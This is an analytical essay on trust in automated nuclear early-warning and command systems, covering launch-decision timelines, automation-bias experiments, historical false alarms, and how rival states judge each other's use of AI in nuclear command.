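# Trust between nuclear rivals in machine-aided warning and decision systems

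## How nuclear warning works and where machines take part

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and networks that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send orders to its forces. Every nuclear-armed state has some version of it. Outsiders know the most about the American version, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Computers have done part of the work since the 1950s. The US military now openly wants artificial intelligence to do more of it, and Russia and China are both pursuing military AI. Each of these governments has to judge how far to trust its own machines and how far to trust a rival whose machines it cannot inspect.

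NC3 must meet two conflicting demands, which Cortino and Murphy (2026) call the "always/never" requirement in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. A president's launch order must always get through, and a weapon must never go off by accident or without that order. Early-warning systems, which use satellites, radars and software to detect missile launches, face much the same conflict. If they are sensitive enough never to miss an attack, they will sometimes raise false alarms.

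### From launch to order

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the most detailed public timetable of the American response to a Russian missile attack, minute by minute. The times are approximate because the timetable is an analyst's reconstruction, not an official document.

A Russian intercontinental missile burns its engines for four to seven minutes. About one minute after launch, an American infrared satellite detects the heat of its exhaust. The data go straight to early-warning teams at several sites, including NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attack on North America, and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces. According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, software first processes the data by comparing the signal with preset thresholds, calculating each missile's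 path, predicting where and when it will land, and checking the result against intelligence databases. By minute four, the human teams must rate the warning as no, medium or high confidence.

If the grade is medium or high, staff notify the president between minutes four and nine and dial whichever advisers they can reach into an emergency conference. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part, the military advisers give their assessment of the apparent attack, and the STRATCOM commander explains the president's options. Blair allows about one minute for that briefing. The other advisers only listen unless the president asks for their views. In exercises and real events, some have failed to join in time.

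Up to this point, warning depends on one kind of sensor. Ground radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere detect the missiles only between minutes ten and fifteen, in mid-flight, because a radar cannot detect a missile that is still below its horizon. The radars provide a useful check because they fail in different ways from infrared detectors. For example, sunlight that causes a false reading in an infrared detector does not affect a radar. American procedure therefore uses two independent sources based on different physical principles, a practice officially called "dual phenomenology", according to the Congressional Research Service.

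Published accounts differ on what must wait for this cross-check. Saltini and colleagues write that the American system triggers an alert only when two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In Blair's timetable, the president is briefed before any radar has detected anything, and Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, also allows that satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president. The accounts are consistent if the two-sensor rule applies to confirming an attack and not to the first phone call. On that reading, the check comes during the decision instead of before it.

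In Blair's timeline, the president can deliberate until about minute 17, which leaves seven minutes after the briefing. This deadline comes from counting back from about minute 27, when the first Russian warheads land. The Pentagon needs about three minutes to confirm the president's identity by code and send a short launch order, the missile crews need two to authenticate it and ready the missiles, and the silo missiles need five to fly out. The deadline is the same however good the evidence is. If the radars report as late as minute 15, the president has two minutes to consider both kinds of evidence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risk, similarly estimates in its own timeline that the president would have two to three minutes, at best, to weigh the options.

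Hays estimates that an intercontinental attack would give 15 to 30 minutes of warning, and a submarine-launched, regional or hypersonic attack only minutes. Blair expects that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines near the American coast would probably escape detection.

### Why the clock runs so fast

The time pressure comes mostly from missiles in silos. Silos are fixed and the rival knows where they are, so a missile still in one when the warheads arrive may be destroyed before it can launch. Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons after detecting an attack and before it lands. According to documents from the National Security Archive, the first missile-warning radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice, which made this option barely possible, and satellites made it more workable from the early 1970s. Further declassified records published by the National Security Archive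 (2019) cover the Carter and Reagan years, when the option entered American war plans and official policy.

Whether a president would use it is another matter. Hays describes three American options: launch on unambiguous warning, launch after the first detonations, or ride out the whole attack and then reply. War plans contain elements of all three, and Washington deliberately keeps its preference vague. (The vocabulary is a nuisance here. Hays uses "launch under attack" for a reply after the first detonations, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative uses the same phrase for firing before any warhead has hit its target.)

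A state that can retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack has a second-strike capability, so it can wait before firing back. Submarines are the main reason it can wait. In Blair's timetable, American submarines begin firing at minutes 35 to 40, after warheads have started to land. Waiting adds little risk for them because the attacker does not know where they are. Their weak point is communication, because an order has to reach them under water, possibly through a damaged network.

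Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has reason to strike first. It usually depends on every side having forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that a state that gave up its silo missiles would run less risk from a mistaken warning, whatever software it used, because it would have no missiles to save by launching early. AI could also increase that risk. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, worries about AI-enhanced sensors that reliably find submarines and mobile launchers. A government that feared losing those forces would have the same reason to launch them early as it has with silo missiles.

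### What machines do now and what AI would add

Automated warning is nearly as old as the hydrogen bomb. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, begin their history with the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, an American air-defence network of the late 1950s. Its computers matched radar tracks of incoming bombers and directed fighters and missiles towards them, a job that had required many people to work fast. When missiles replaced bombers and travel times fell from hours to minutes, the United States handed more of the work to computers.

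Saltini and colleagues report that software now assesses threats from the combined sensor feeds, tracks the readiness of nuclear forces, presents commanders with options and their consequences, and composes the launch message once a person has decided. These are decision-support systems in the broad sense, since they gather or interpret information, recommend options or transmit orders, but leave the choice to a person. Much of this software runs on preset thresholds and pre-programmed steps, unlike the neural networks behind most recent AI. Messmer (2025) explains in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that a rules-based system follows the same rules every time, so engineers can reproduce and trace what it did. A neural network recognises patterns in data, and people often cannot reconstruct how it reached a result.

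The proposed uses of AI span the whole chain. In sensor fusion, a model would combine satellite, radar and other data to tell real warheads from decoys and real launches from noise. Language models would summarise intelligence reports. Planning software would keep generating and re-ranking strike options as targets moved, and communications software would route orders around jammed or broken links. Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred part of their account because so much of NC3 is secret.

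Hays thinks well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and so leave more time for consultation. Messmer also thinks AI could give leaders more time, but sees a risk of new false alarms, since nuclear crises are rare and there is very little data to train a model to recognize one. Faster software can shorten the steps between the first satellite signal and the president's briefing, but it cannot make a ground radar detect missiles that are still below the horizon. Some of the minutes saved would therefore come before the second sensor has reported, when the evidence of an attack is weakest.

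Today's warning satellites have gone through certification, a formal process meant to ensure that a system performs exactly as intended, even under attack. The Pentagon is now adding more satellites in more orbits, and Hays asks how much weight commanders should give to lower-quality data from systems that lack this certification. The designers of an AI model that combines both kinds of data into one picture would have to decide how much weight to give each.

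AI can also influence a nuclear decision without being installed in NC3. Shanahan considers this almost certain to happen. An analyst might use a language model in preparing an assessment of a conventional war. That assessment might feed into a second one, which might shape what the president hears about the rival's intentions. Nobody in the conference would necessarily know that a model had been used.

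Handing the launch decision itself to a machine is a separate idea, and it has very few supporters. Lin writes that no serious proposal for it has emerged, which is perhaps a little strong. McDonnell and colleagues cite a 2019 article in which Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin called for an American "dead hand", an AI-based command system that would overcome the shortage of time. Luke O'Brien replied that an AI decision-maker would be a recipe for disaster, partly because a war could destroy the sensors on which it relied. (The Soviet Union did build a retaliation system, Perimeter, which reportedly allows some automated operation.)

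Still, the line between supporting a decision and making it is not always clear. Lin imagines machines doing everything from reading the sensors to giving the leader a high-confidence recommendation. A human is nominally in control because a person makes the decision, but that person has only the information the machines supplied and, on Blair's timetable, about seven minutes to question it.

### What is public about the three largest programmes

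The United States discloses the most. It is replacing much of its NC3 hardware, which also gives it an opportunity to introduce new software. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost at $154 billion for 2025 to 2034. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told a Senate committee that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions, and he spoke of opportunities to bring it into the nuclear systems architecture. He also repeated the American promise to keep a human "in the loop".

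Specialists disagree about what this record shows. Shanahan wrote six months later that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems, which is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony unless Shanahan meant "directly" in a narrow sense. Saltini and colleagues think integration is very probably under way already, and they point to the work that OpenAI and Anthropic do with American nuclear weapons laboratories. That evidence is also weak, because testing a language model at a laboratory is very different from installing it in a warning centre. The safest statement is Lin's, from mid-2025, that the public does not know how any particular country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command and control.

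The 2023 history by McDonnell and colleagues describes long-standing automation in Russian early warning, missile defence and command, and newer work on AI in the same areas. They identify fear as part of the motive. The Russian General Staff expects leading powers to use AI widely in war, and it worries that better American capabilities will expose Russia's second-strike forces. Russian military writers insist on a human in the loop for nuclear operations. This evidence does not establish which systems Russian warning centres use in 2026.

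Saltini and colleagues describe China's NC3 as simpler than the American or Russian systems and free of Cold War equipment, which would make new technology quicker to install. The Wikipedia article *Launch on warning* cites a 2024 Pentagon report that China was shifting towards launch on warning. This is a rival's assessment, cited second-hand, and should be treated with some caution. If it is right, Chinese leaders will depend on their warning machines in a way that a policy of waiting for the first detonation did not require. It is unknown which parts of that warning chain, if any, use AI.

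### Trust in machines and trust between states

Trust in a machine is an expectation about its performance, in this case that the warning system will report a real attack and raise no false alarms. Engineers can test the system, count its errors and repair it. The aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on the machine as much as its reliability warrants. People may instead ignore a good system after a few false alarms, or accept its output without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias.

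Trust between states is the expectation that a rival will do as it says, for instance by keeping a person in charge of launch. The evidence for it is poorer than the evidence for trusting a radar, because a rival government, unlike a radar, may have several motives to deceive. As Lin points out, inspectors cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code that is actually running on it, and a determined state could disguise the purpose of that code fairly easily.

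A government needs both kinds of trust. Russian generals might fully believe an American promise that a human being will make every launch decision, but still fear that faulty American software will show that person an attack that is not happening. Or they might think the software is excellent but the promise is false. In either case they have a reason to prepare for a sudden launch, and better Russian radar would not remove that reason. Shanahan argues that the perception that a state is putting AI into its nuclear command, or thinking of reducing human oversight, could be destabilising even if the perception is wrong.

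## How a state comes to trust or doubt its own machines

A state trusts its warning system only as far as certain people do: the officers on watch, the commanders who grade a warning, and the leader who has to act on it. Psychologists have studied for decades how people in cockpits, hospitals and control rooms come to rely on automation. John Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They argue that people base this attitude on information about how the machine has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do.

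People judge a machine's reliability in different ways. A radar operator with ten years on the same equipment relies on experience, and an engineer who helped write the software relies on technical understanding. A president usually has neither and relies on reputation, which includes the certificate on the equipment and the rank of the officer presenting the warning. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) borrow a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. They use "trust" for belief in a specific actor, which often grows out of shared experience, and "confidence" for faith in the surrounding arrangements, such as the programmers, the testers and the evaluation process. A president's faith in a warning satellite is confidence in this sense.

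Lee and See's standard for this attitude is calibrated trust. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), had already named the two ways of missing it, misuse (relying on a machine too much) and disuse (relying on it too little). Researchers now more often speak of automation bias and algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, split automation bias into errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine raised no alert, and errors of commission, where they act on a wrong output. Operators in a warning centre would make an error of omission if they did nothing at the start of a real attack because the screen was clear, and an error of commission if they treated a false alarm as an attack.

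Both kinds of misjudgement have killed people in conventional war. In 2003 the automated tracking and identification functions of the American Patriot air-defence missile contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn put part of the blame on an organisation that left the system on its automated settings by default. Kahn and colleagues give the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 by the USS Vincennes in 1988 as the opposite case: the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner, and the crew, under extreme stress, put their own wrong judgement in its place. (The US Navy's inquiry was narrower. It found that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while members of the crew reported that it was descending.)

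People are more likely to over-rely on a very reliable machine. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. The likely reason is that people stop checking a machine that is always right. Nuclear warning and command equipment has to be very reliable, so the people who work with it get little practice at catching its mistakes.

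### Too little experience to learn from

No country has ever detected a nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one. Warning crews practise on missile tests and space launches, which their satellites detect regularly, and they can compare what they detected with what flew. But a test launch is usually a single missile in peacetime. No crew has seen how the sensors, software and communications lines would perform if hundreds of missiles came at once while an enemy was jamming or destroying that equipment. Nobody therefore knows how often the whole system would miss or garble a real attack, which is half of what an operator would need to know for calibrated trust.

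The other half, the rate of false alarms, is easier to observe. In a Senate report of October 1980, Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 147 alarms in eighteen months that American officers had to evaluate as possible threats. The officers quickly dismissed nearly all of them. Only a handful were serious enough to put forces on a higher alert. Engineers then changed the equipment that had failed, so even what operators learned from those few alarms no longer fully applied to the system.

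Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became US defense secretary, argued in 1987 that the wartime performance of a command system cannot be reduced to one number. The chance of getting a message through changes from minute to minute as explosions disturb the atmosphere and block radio, aircraft fly in and out of range, backup batteries run down, and some links come back. Staff would also improvise, but a peacetime test cannot include much improvisation because the procedures being tested exist largely to prevent it.

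In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, Hayes (2026) builds on Carter's argument to criticise the figures that American commanders use. (Peter Hayes is not the Hays of *On the Precipice*.) He examines a STRATCOM instruction of June 2020 that his organisation, the Nautilus Institute, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The instruction sets out how the armed services are to test nuclear weapons and turn the results into planning figures. The central figure, damage expectancy, is the probability of doing the desired damage to a target. Planners calculate it by multiplying the probability that the weapon arrives by the probability that it then does enough damage. The probability of arrival is the product of four probabilities: that the weapon survives until launch, that it works, that it gets through the enemy's defences, and that it does not hit high ground on the way.

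The figure for arrival does not include the chance that the crew receives a valid order and carries it out in time. The services estimate that chance separately, and STRATCOM uses it to find faults and trends. Hayes gives an example with invented numbers. If a missile works 90 per cent of the time and its crew has an 85 per cent chance of receiving the order and acting on it, the probability of both is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5 per cent, so a commander who saw only the 90 per cent figure would overestimate how dependable the force was.

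Hayes finds similar trouble with the communications links. STRATCOM grades the radio link between airborne command posts and missile silos over twelve months of exercises, rating 99 per cent connectivity as satisfactory and anything below 96 per cent as unacceptable. The instruction doesn't explain how a drop in that grade should lower the estimate for the whole chain. Each service chooses its own method of estimating crew performance, subject to STRATCOM's approval, so the results may not be comparable. The framework also predates the current push for AI. It has no measures of how often an algorithm raises a false alarm or how well it holds up when an enemy feeds it misleading data, although Hayes allows that STRATCOM may have revised the framework since.

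He concludes that such figures could give commanders, and above all the president, an illusion of control that makes them readier to use nuclear weapons. The accounting gap is real and he documents it well. His claim about how the figures affect presidents is speculative, since he offers no evidence that any president has seen them or been swayed by them. The instruction also covers sending orders and delivering weapons, and its numbers don't measure how often the warning system is wrong. His criticism applies to warning figures only to the extent that they, too, come from peacetime and will be read in a war.

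Hayes's best witness is General John Hyten, who headed STRATCOM when he told Congress in 2019 that he had not once lost contact with the nuclear force in 27 months. Hyten took this as proof of how reliable the system was. He added that he could not really explain it, because people had built the system fifty years earlier along different pathways. That is a great deal of experience with very little understanding, and all of the experience comes from peacetime. (Hayes also quotes a former commander, Kevin Chilton, who said in 2023 that he lacked the information to judge the network's robustness. Chilton had left the post twelve years before, so this is hardly surprising.)

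### Experiments in place of experience

Researchers can at least test how people treat a machine's advice when the right answer is known. Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest such experiment on a national security task and published the journal version of their study in 2024. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the main nuclear rivals (Russia, China and the United States), Britain, France, Sweden, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The samples represented the whole adult population except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities.

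Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They practised on five images, with no time limit, and learned after each whether they had been right. They then completed ten scored rounds, in which they had ten or seven seconds and the image hid some or all of the aircraft's distinguishing features. After each answer, most participants received a suggestion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still going through it, and they randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct. Participants could then change their answer. A control group got no suggestion.

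Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. Their main result is that people in the middle of the index switched most often after advice from the algorithm. With other factors held at their averages, they switched 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for people at the bottom and 16 per cent for those at the top. For familiarity alone, the rates were 19 per cent at the bottom, 29 per cent in the middle and 22 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate what they know. On their reading, complete newcomers are wary of AI, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot are more discriminating.

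Telling participants that the algorithm had been extensively tested also made them substantially more likely to follow it if their general trust in AI was above average. It made much less difference to those with below-average trust. Self-confidence made people less likely to follow the algorithm. Participants who got every practice image wrong changed their answers over 25 per cent of the time when an AI advised them, against 18 per cent for those with a perfect practice score. Participants followed a well-tested human more readily than a well-tested algorithm, but they preferred a partly tested algorithm to a partly trained human.

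The headline switching rates combine automation bias with good use of the algorithm, because they include people who changed a wrong answer after correct advice, which is what a decision aid is for. A separate analysis of accuracy partly separates the two. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background made better use of the algorithm, with accuracy rising from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent. Only 25 of roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly, so the steep fall in switching among the most knowledgeable rests on few people. The task was also a quick judgement about one aircraft with nothing at stake, which is very different from deciding whether a country is under attack.

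Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested this by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and comparing them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In theory, officers might defer to machines to save time, or they might have learned to question them. The cadets were less likely than the public to misjudge the advice, and their trust was better calibrated.

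The result is encouraging, but its cause is uncertain, as Kahn and colleagues admit. Fewer than half of the cadets they contacted completed the survey, and those who did were volunteers who earned a little course credit. The comparison group had also answered at least 22 months earlier, and chatbots spread widely in between. Some of the apparent effect of military education may instead come from two more years of living with AI.

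It is also unclear whether good habits last. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton research in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A cadet who does well in a twelve-minute survey might do worse after a year of night shifts with a system that has not yet failed.

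### Three alarms that people disbelieved

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska and in the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack on its way to the United States. Data from a test scenario had got into the live warning computers. Officers convened a conference to assess the threat, fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. The picture on the screens looked right, because American specialists had designed the scenario to look like a Soviet attack. What gave it away was a check with the warning sites themselves. The satellites and radars that should have been the source of the picture had detected nothing, and the alarm was over in about six minutes. (It was long enough to draw a worried letter from Leonid Brezhnev once the story was out.)

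The alarm of 3 June 1980 looked much less convincing. Strategic Air Command's displays showed two missiles coming from submarines, then many more, then none, then missiles from Soviet silos. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers changed in ways that made no military sense, the displays at different command posts did not match, and NORAD's own sensors again showed no attack. The same thing happened three days later, which helped engineers trace the fault to a computer chip worth 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to prove that its lines were working. These had the same form as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the failing chip had been replacing zeros with twos.

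The Soviet Union had its own false alarm in September 1983, and the officer in charge had less evidence to judge it by. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the satellite warning centre south of Moscow when the computer reported the launch of an American missile, then four more, and rated the information as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm before he could be sure. He later said he had reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new and, he thought, rushed into service. Ground radars could have detected real missiles only some minutes later, and they never detected any. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had lined up with a satellite's view of the missile fields and triggered its infrared sensor.

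Human judgement was only part of the safeguard in 1979 and 1980, although people often cite these incidents as proof that it is the safeguard. The officers asked the right question, but they relied on other machines to answer it, using sensors that did not share the fault. Had the same fault corrupted the raw sensor data, they would have had much less reason to disbelieve their screens. Modern proposals to fuse all the sensor data in one AI model therefore deserve some suspicion, since the operator may then have nothing separate to check.

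Petrov comes closer to the popular version. He was an engineer who knew the system well, and he fits the far end of Horowitz and Kahn's curve, where people who understand a technology defer to it less. But he was also very lucky. He later put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. He assumed a real attack would be massive, which would have led him to dismiss a small strike meant to kill the leadership. An officer who distrusts a new system will also reject its true alarms along with its false ones. Since no true alarm has ever come, nobody knows how often an officer like Petrov would have dismissed a real attack.

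Three successes are also too few to show that officers can reliably recognise a convincing false alarm. If officers had a fixed 63 per cent chance of believing such an alarm, they would still get three out of three right about one time in twenty (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). Three successes therefore cannot rule out, at the usual 95 per cent standard, that officers would fail more often than not. The Senate report's 147 alarms, with no failures among them, lower the upper limit on the failure rate to about 2 per cent by the same reasoning. But most of those alarms were easy to dismiss, and the rate that matters is the one for hard cases. The sample is also biased, because a launch on a false alarm might have left no one to compile it.

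The three cases show only that human judgement worked each time, with help that may not always be available. In each case the officers had some independent evidence or background knowledge to compare with the machine's warning, and the political situation gave them no specific reason to expect an attack that day. Relations were bad in September 1983, weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner, but the two countries were not fighting. Because real attacks are so rare, almost any single alarm is likely to be false, and an operator who assumes so in peacetime will nearly always be right. That assumption would be much less justified during a war between the two countries.

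### Software that assesses a rival

A launch alarm has a great advantage over most intelligence because it is proved right or wrong within half an hour, when the warheads either land or don't. Software that estimates a rival's strength or intentions gets no such test.

In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, ran a computer model called VRYAN, from the Russian for a surprise nuclear missile attack. *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a secret 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, released in 2015, describes the model. VRYAN weighed some 40,000 pieces of military, political and economic data and scored Soviet power on a scale that fixed American power at 100. KGB experts reportedly thought the Soviet Union was safe at 60 but dangerously weak below 40, when the United States might be tempted to strike first. By 1984 the score had fallen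 to 45.

The model's precision was misleading. Its weights reflected a judgement about which factors had decided the Second World War, and it is hard to see how such a tally could measure an American president's willingness to start a nuclear war. The inputs were a worse problem. Moscow had ordered KGB stations abroad to look for signs of Western preparations for a surprise attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, later said that his colleagues sent in alarming reports they did not believe, because headquarters had asked for them. Headquarters then read the reports as confirmation. As a result, the information people entered into the model reflected what their superiors already feared.

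If VRYAN's score fell and no attack came, this proved nothing, since the Americans might still be waiting for their moment. Nobody in the KGB could therefore have learned from the model's record that it was too pessimistic. The public evidence does not show how much the Soviet leadership relied on the score. They had plenty of other reasons to be afraid, and may have valued the model mainly because its results matched what they already believed.

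A more recent case involves an ordinary chatbot. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026), which is based on unnamed sources, describes an intelligence report that circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. The intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which summarises CNN's reporting, four sources described the move towards an interception, and two of them said that armed personnel were getting ready to board. Aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and found that the claim was false.

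Ynetnews, an Israeli news site, reports CNN's account of how the error arose. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest. The system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

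That second use may have done more damage than the first. Many officers would have treated an answer on a chatbot's screen with some caution. But commanders are used to believing standard intelligence reports, because a report normally means that a trained person has gathered the evidence, weighed it and stood behind the result. The format used to be a fair sign of that work, since writing the report took about as much effort as doing the analysis. A language model can produce the report without the analysis, so the readers' trust, though reasonable for intelligence reports in general, was badly misplaced here.

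In this case, people relied too much on a machine without knowing that they were relying on one. Training like West Point's would have helped them little, because it teaches cadets how to treat advice they know comes from an algorithm. Shanahan had warned that an analyst's use of a language model could pass unnoticed from one assessment to the next until it reached a president. The Chinese ship report went through the first stages of that process in a conventional operation, and got as far as aircraft in the air.

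Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, described the underlying weakness some months before CNN's story appeared. They argue that language models generate text according to what is probable rather than what is true, so the same process produces both true and false statements. Because the text reads like the work of someone who has thought the matter through, people tend to defer to it even more than to other computer output. The polished report seems a good example, although it is not known whether its readers found the prose persuasive or trusted the report because of its letterhead.

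The story calls for some caution because the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. That last difference may be small. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a former senior official who told CNN that the internal tools are mostly commercial ones "wearing lipstick". The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* inflates this to World War III, which goes well beyond the evidence. Boarding a Chinese ship by mistake would have been a serious incident between two nuclear powers, but several more decisions would have had to go wrong before it became a war.

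It is also unclear why anyone checked again. If a rule required a second check before a boarding, the system worked, though late. But an officer may simply have been curious, in which case the outcome owed as much to luck as Petrov's did. Officials' accounts of current practice to CNN make luck the more likely explanation. They said that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under different instructions, and that no common standard sets out how to check AI-generated information before someone acts on it. Veteran intelligence officers added that the tools have increased the pressure to publish quickly, and that younger analysts are more inclined to accept the output without question.

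## How a state judges its rival's machines

The world had an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles. Brussels Signal's *States increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power* (2026) takes these figures from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Researchers making such estimates have something physical to count. Satellites photograph missile silos, submarines have a known number of launch tubes, and until 2020 American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases to check the totals.

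Nobody publishes a comparable figure for how automated a nuclear force is, and it is hard to say what the unit would be. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that AI cannot be counted as easily as planes and missiles. Two governments are therefore likely to reach different conclusions about how AI has changed the balance between them.

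### What an outsider can see

A state can start with its rival's published doctrine. Russia's 2020 doctrine reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving reliable data that ballistic missiles were attacking Russia or its allies. The 2024 version extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Pavel Podvig, who runs an independent project on Russian nuclear forces, thinks this clearly allows for launch on warning, but in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) he does not conclude that Russia would do it. The wording may be meant to make an attacker less certain of the outcome, and he thinks the reasons that led Soviet commanders to wait for the first detonations still hold.

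A state's purchases are harder to fake than its doctrine, but they reveal less about use. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), a survey of open evidence by Lora Saalman of SIPRI, lists Chinese military contracts for an AI-based platform that warns of cyberattacks and for software that builds decision-making models. The contracts do not show whether the software ended up in a nuclear command post or in an office that translates foreign documents.

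Exercises show how quickly forces go on alert and which headquarters communicate with each other, but an order that reaches a crew in two minutes could have come from an officer working quickly or from a program. Speeches can be even vaguer. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes General Cotton telling a 2024 conference that STRATCOM was exploring "all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" to modernise nuclear command. A foreign analyst could take this to mean anything from better maintenance records to software that recommends targets.

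Failures are probably the most informative evidence an outsider sees, because governments rarely stage them. But the failures that become public are a biased sample. American newspapers reported the U.S. false alarm of November 1979 within days, while the Soviet false alarm that Stanislav Petrov handled in 1983 stayed secret until the 1990s. Anyone comparing the two warning systems in 1984 by their public failures would have thought the Soviet one was much better.

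An outsider cannot see the code, the settings or the authority to override the machine. Settings matter as much as code. The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 could also run with more human involvement, and a satellite photograph of a battery would look the same either way. Authority depends partly on custom. A regulation may allow a colonel to overrule the computer, but whether he does so may depend on what happened to the last colonel who tried. Because a software update can change the degree of automation without moving any missiles, a correct judgement may become wrong within months.

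The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is a statement or action that a government can produce whether or not its message is true. An index is evidence that people believe is hard to fake because it is closely tied to a government's capabilities or intentions. For example, a row of missile silos is an index of how many missiles a country could launch. Most public evidence about automation consists of signals.

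### Where the errors come from

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis argued that leaders fit new information into what they already believe. He thought this could be reasonable, since scientists do it too and nobody could function if they rebuilt their whole picture of the world after every report. But the more ambiguous the evidence, the more existing beliefs determine the conclusion. Evidence about a rival's automation is very ambiguous, so a government will usually judge the rival's machines by its existing opinion of the rival.

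Military planners have to prepare for attacks that are possible but unlikely, but a state can misjudge its rival if it treats these worst-case assumptions as estimates of what the rival is doing. In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), KGB chairman Yuri Andropov defined his agency's "main objective" as not missing the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. An officer under that instruction would face serious consequences for overlooking a sign of war but few for reporting a false one.

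According to Podvig, Americans similarly mistook the Soviet missile programme of the 1970s for an attempt to gain a first-strike capability, although the Soviet Union had neither the ability nor a plan to strike American strategic forces first. He draws on Soviet documents and interviews that American analysts did not have at the time. When Moscow promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, Washington was sceptical.

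A Chinese planner inclined to assume the worst about American AI could easily find material to support that view. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at US national laboratories would use its models, including for work on nuclear weapons security. The stated purpose of the nuclear work was to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials. But the planner would see a chatbot company, a nuclear weapons laboratory and a supercomputer in the same announcement, and might infer that the models would also be used to develop or operate nuclear weapons.

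Mirror-imaging, the opposite habit, is assuming that the rival does things as we do. Podvig thinks it almost certain that the Soviet General Secretary could not order a nuclear strike by himself. The procedure called for a conference that probably included the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. An American might naturally assume that the Soviet leader could act alone, because an American president can.

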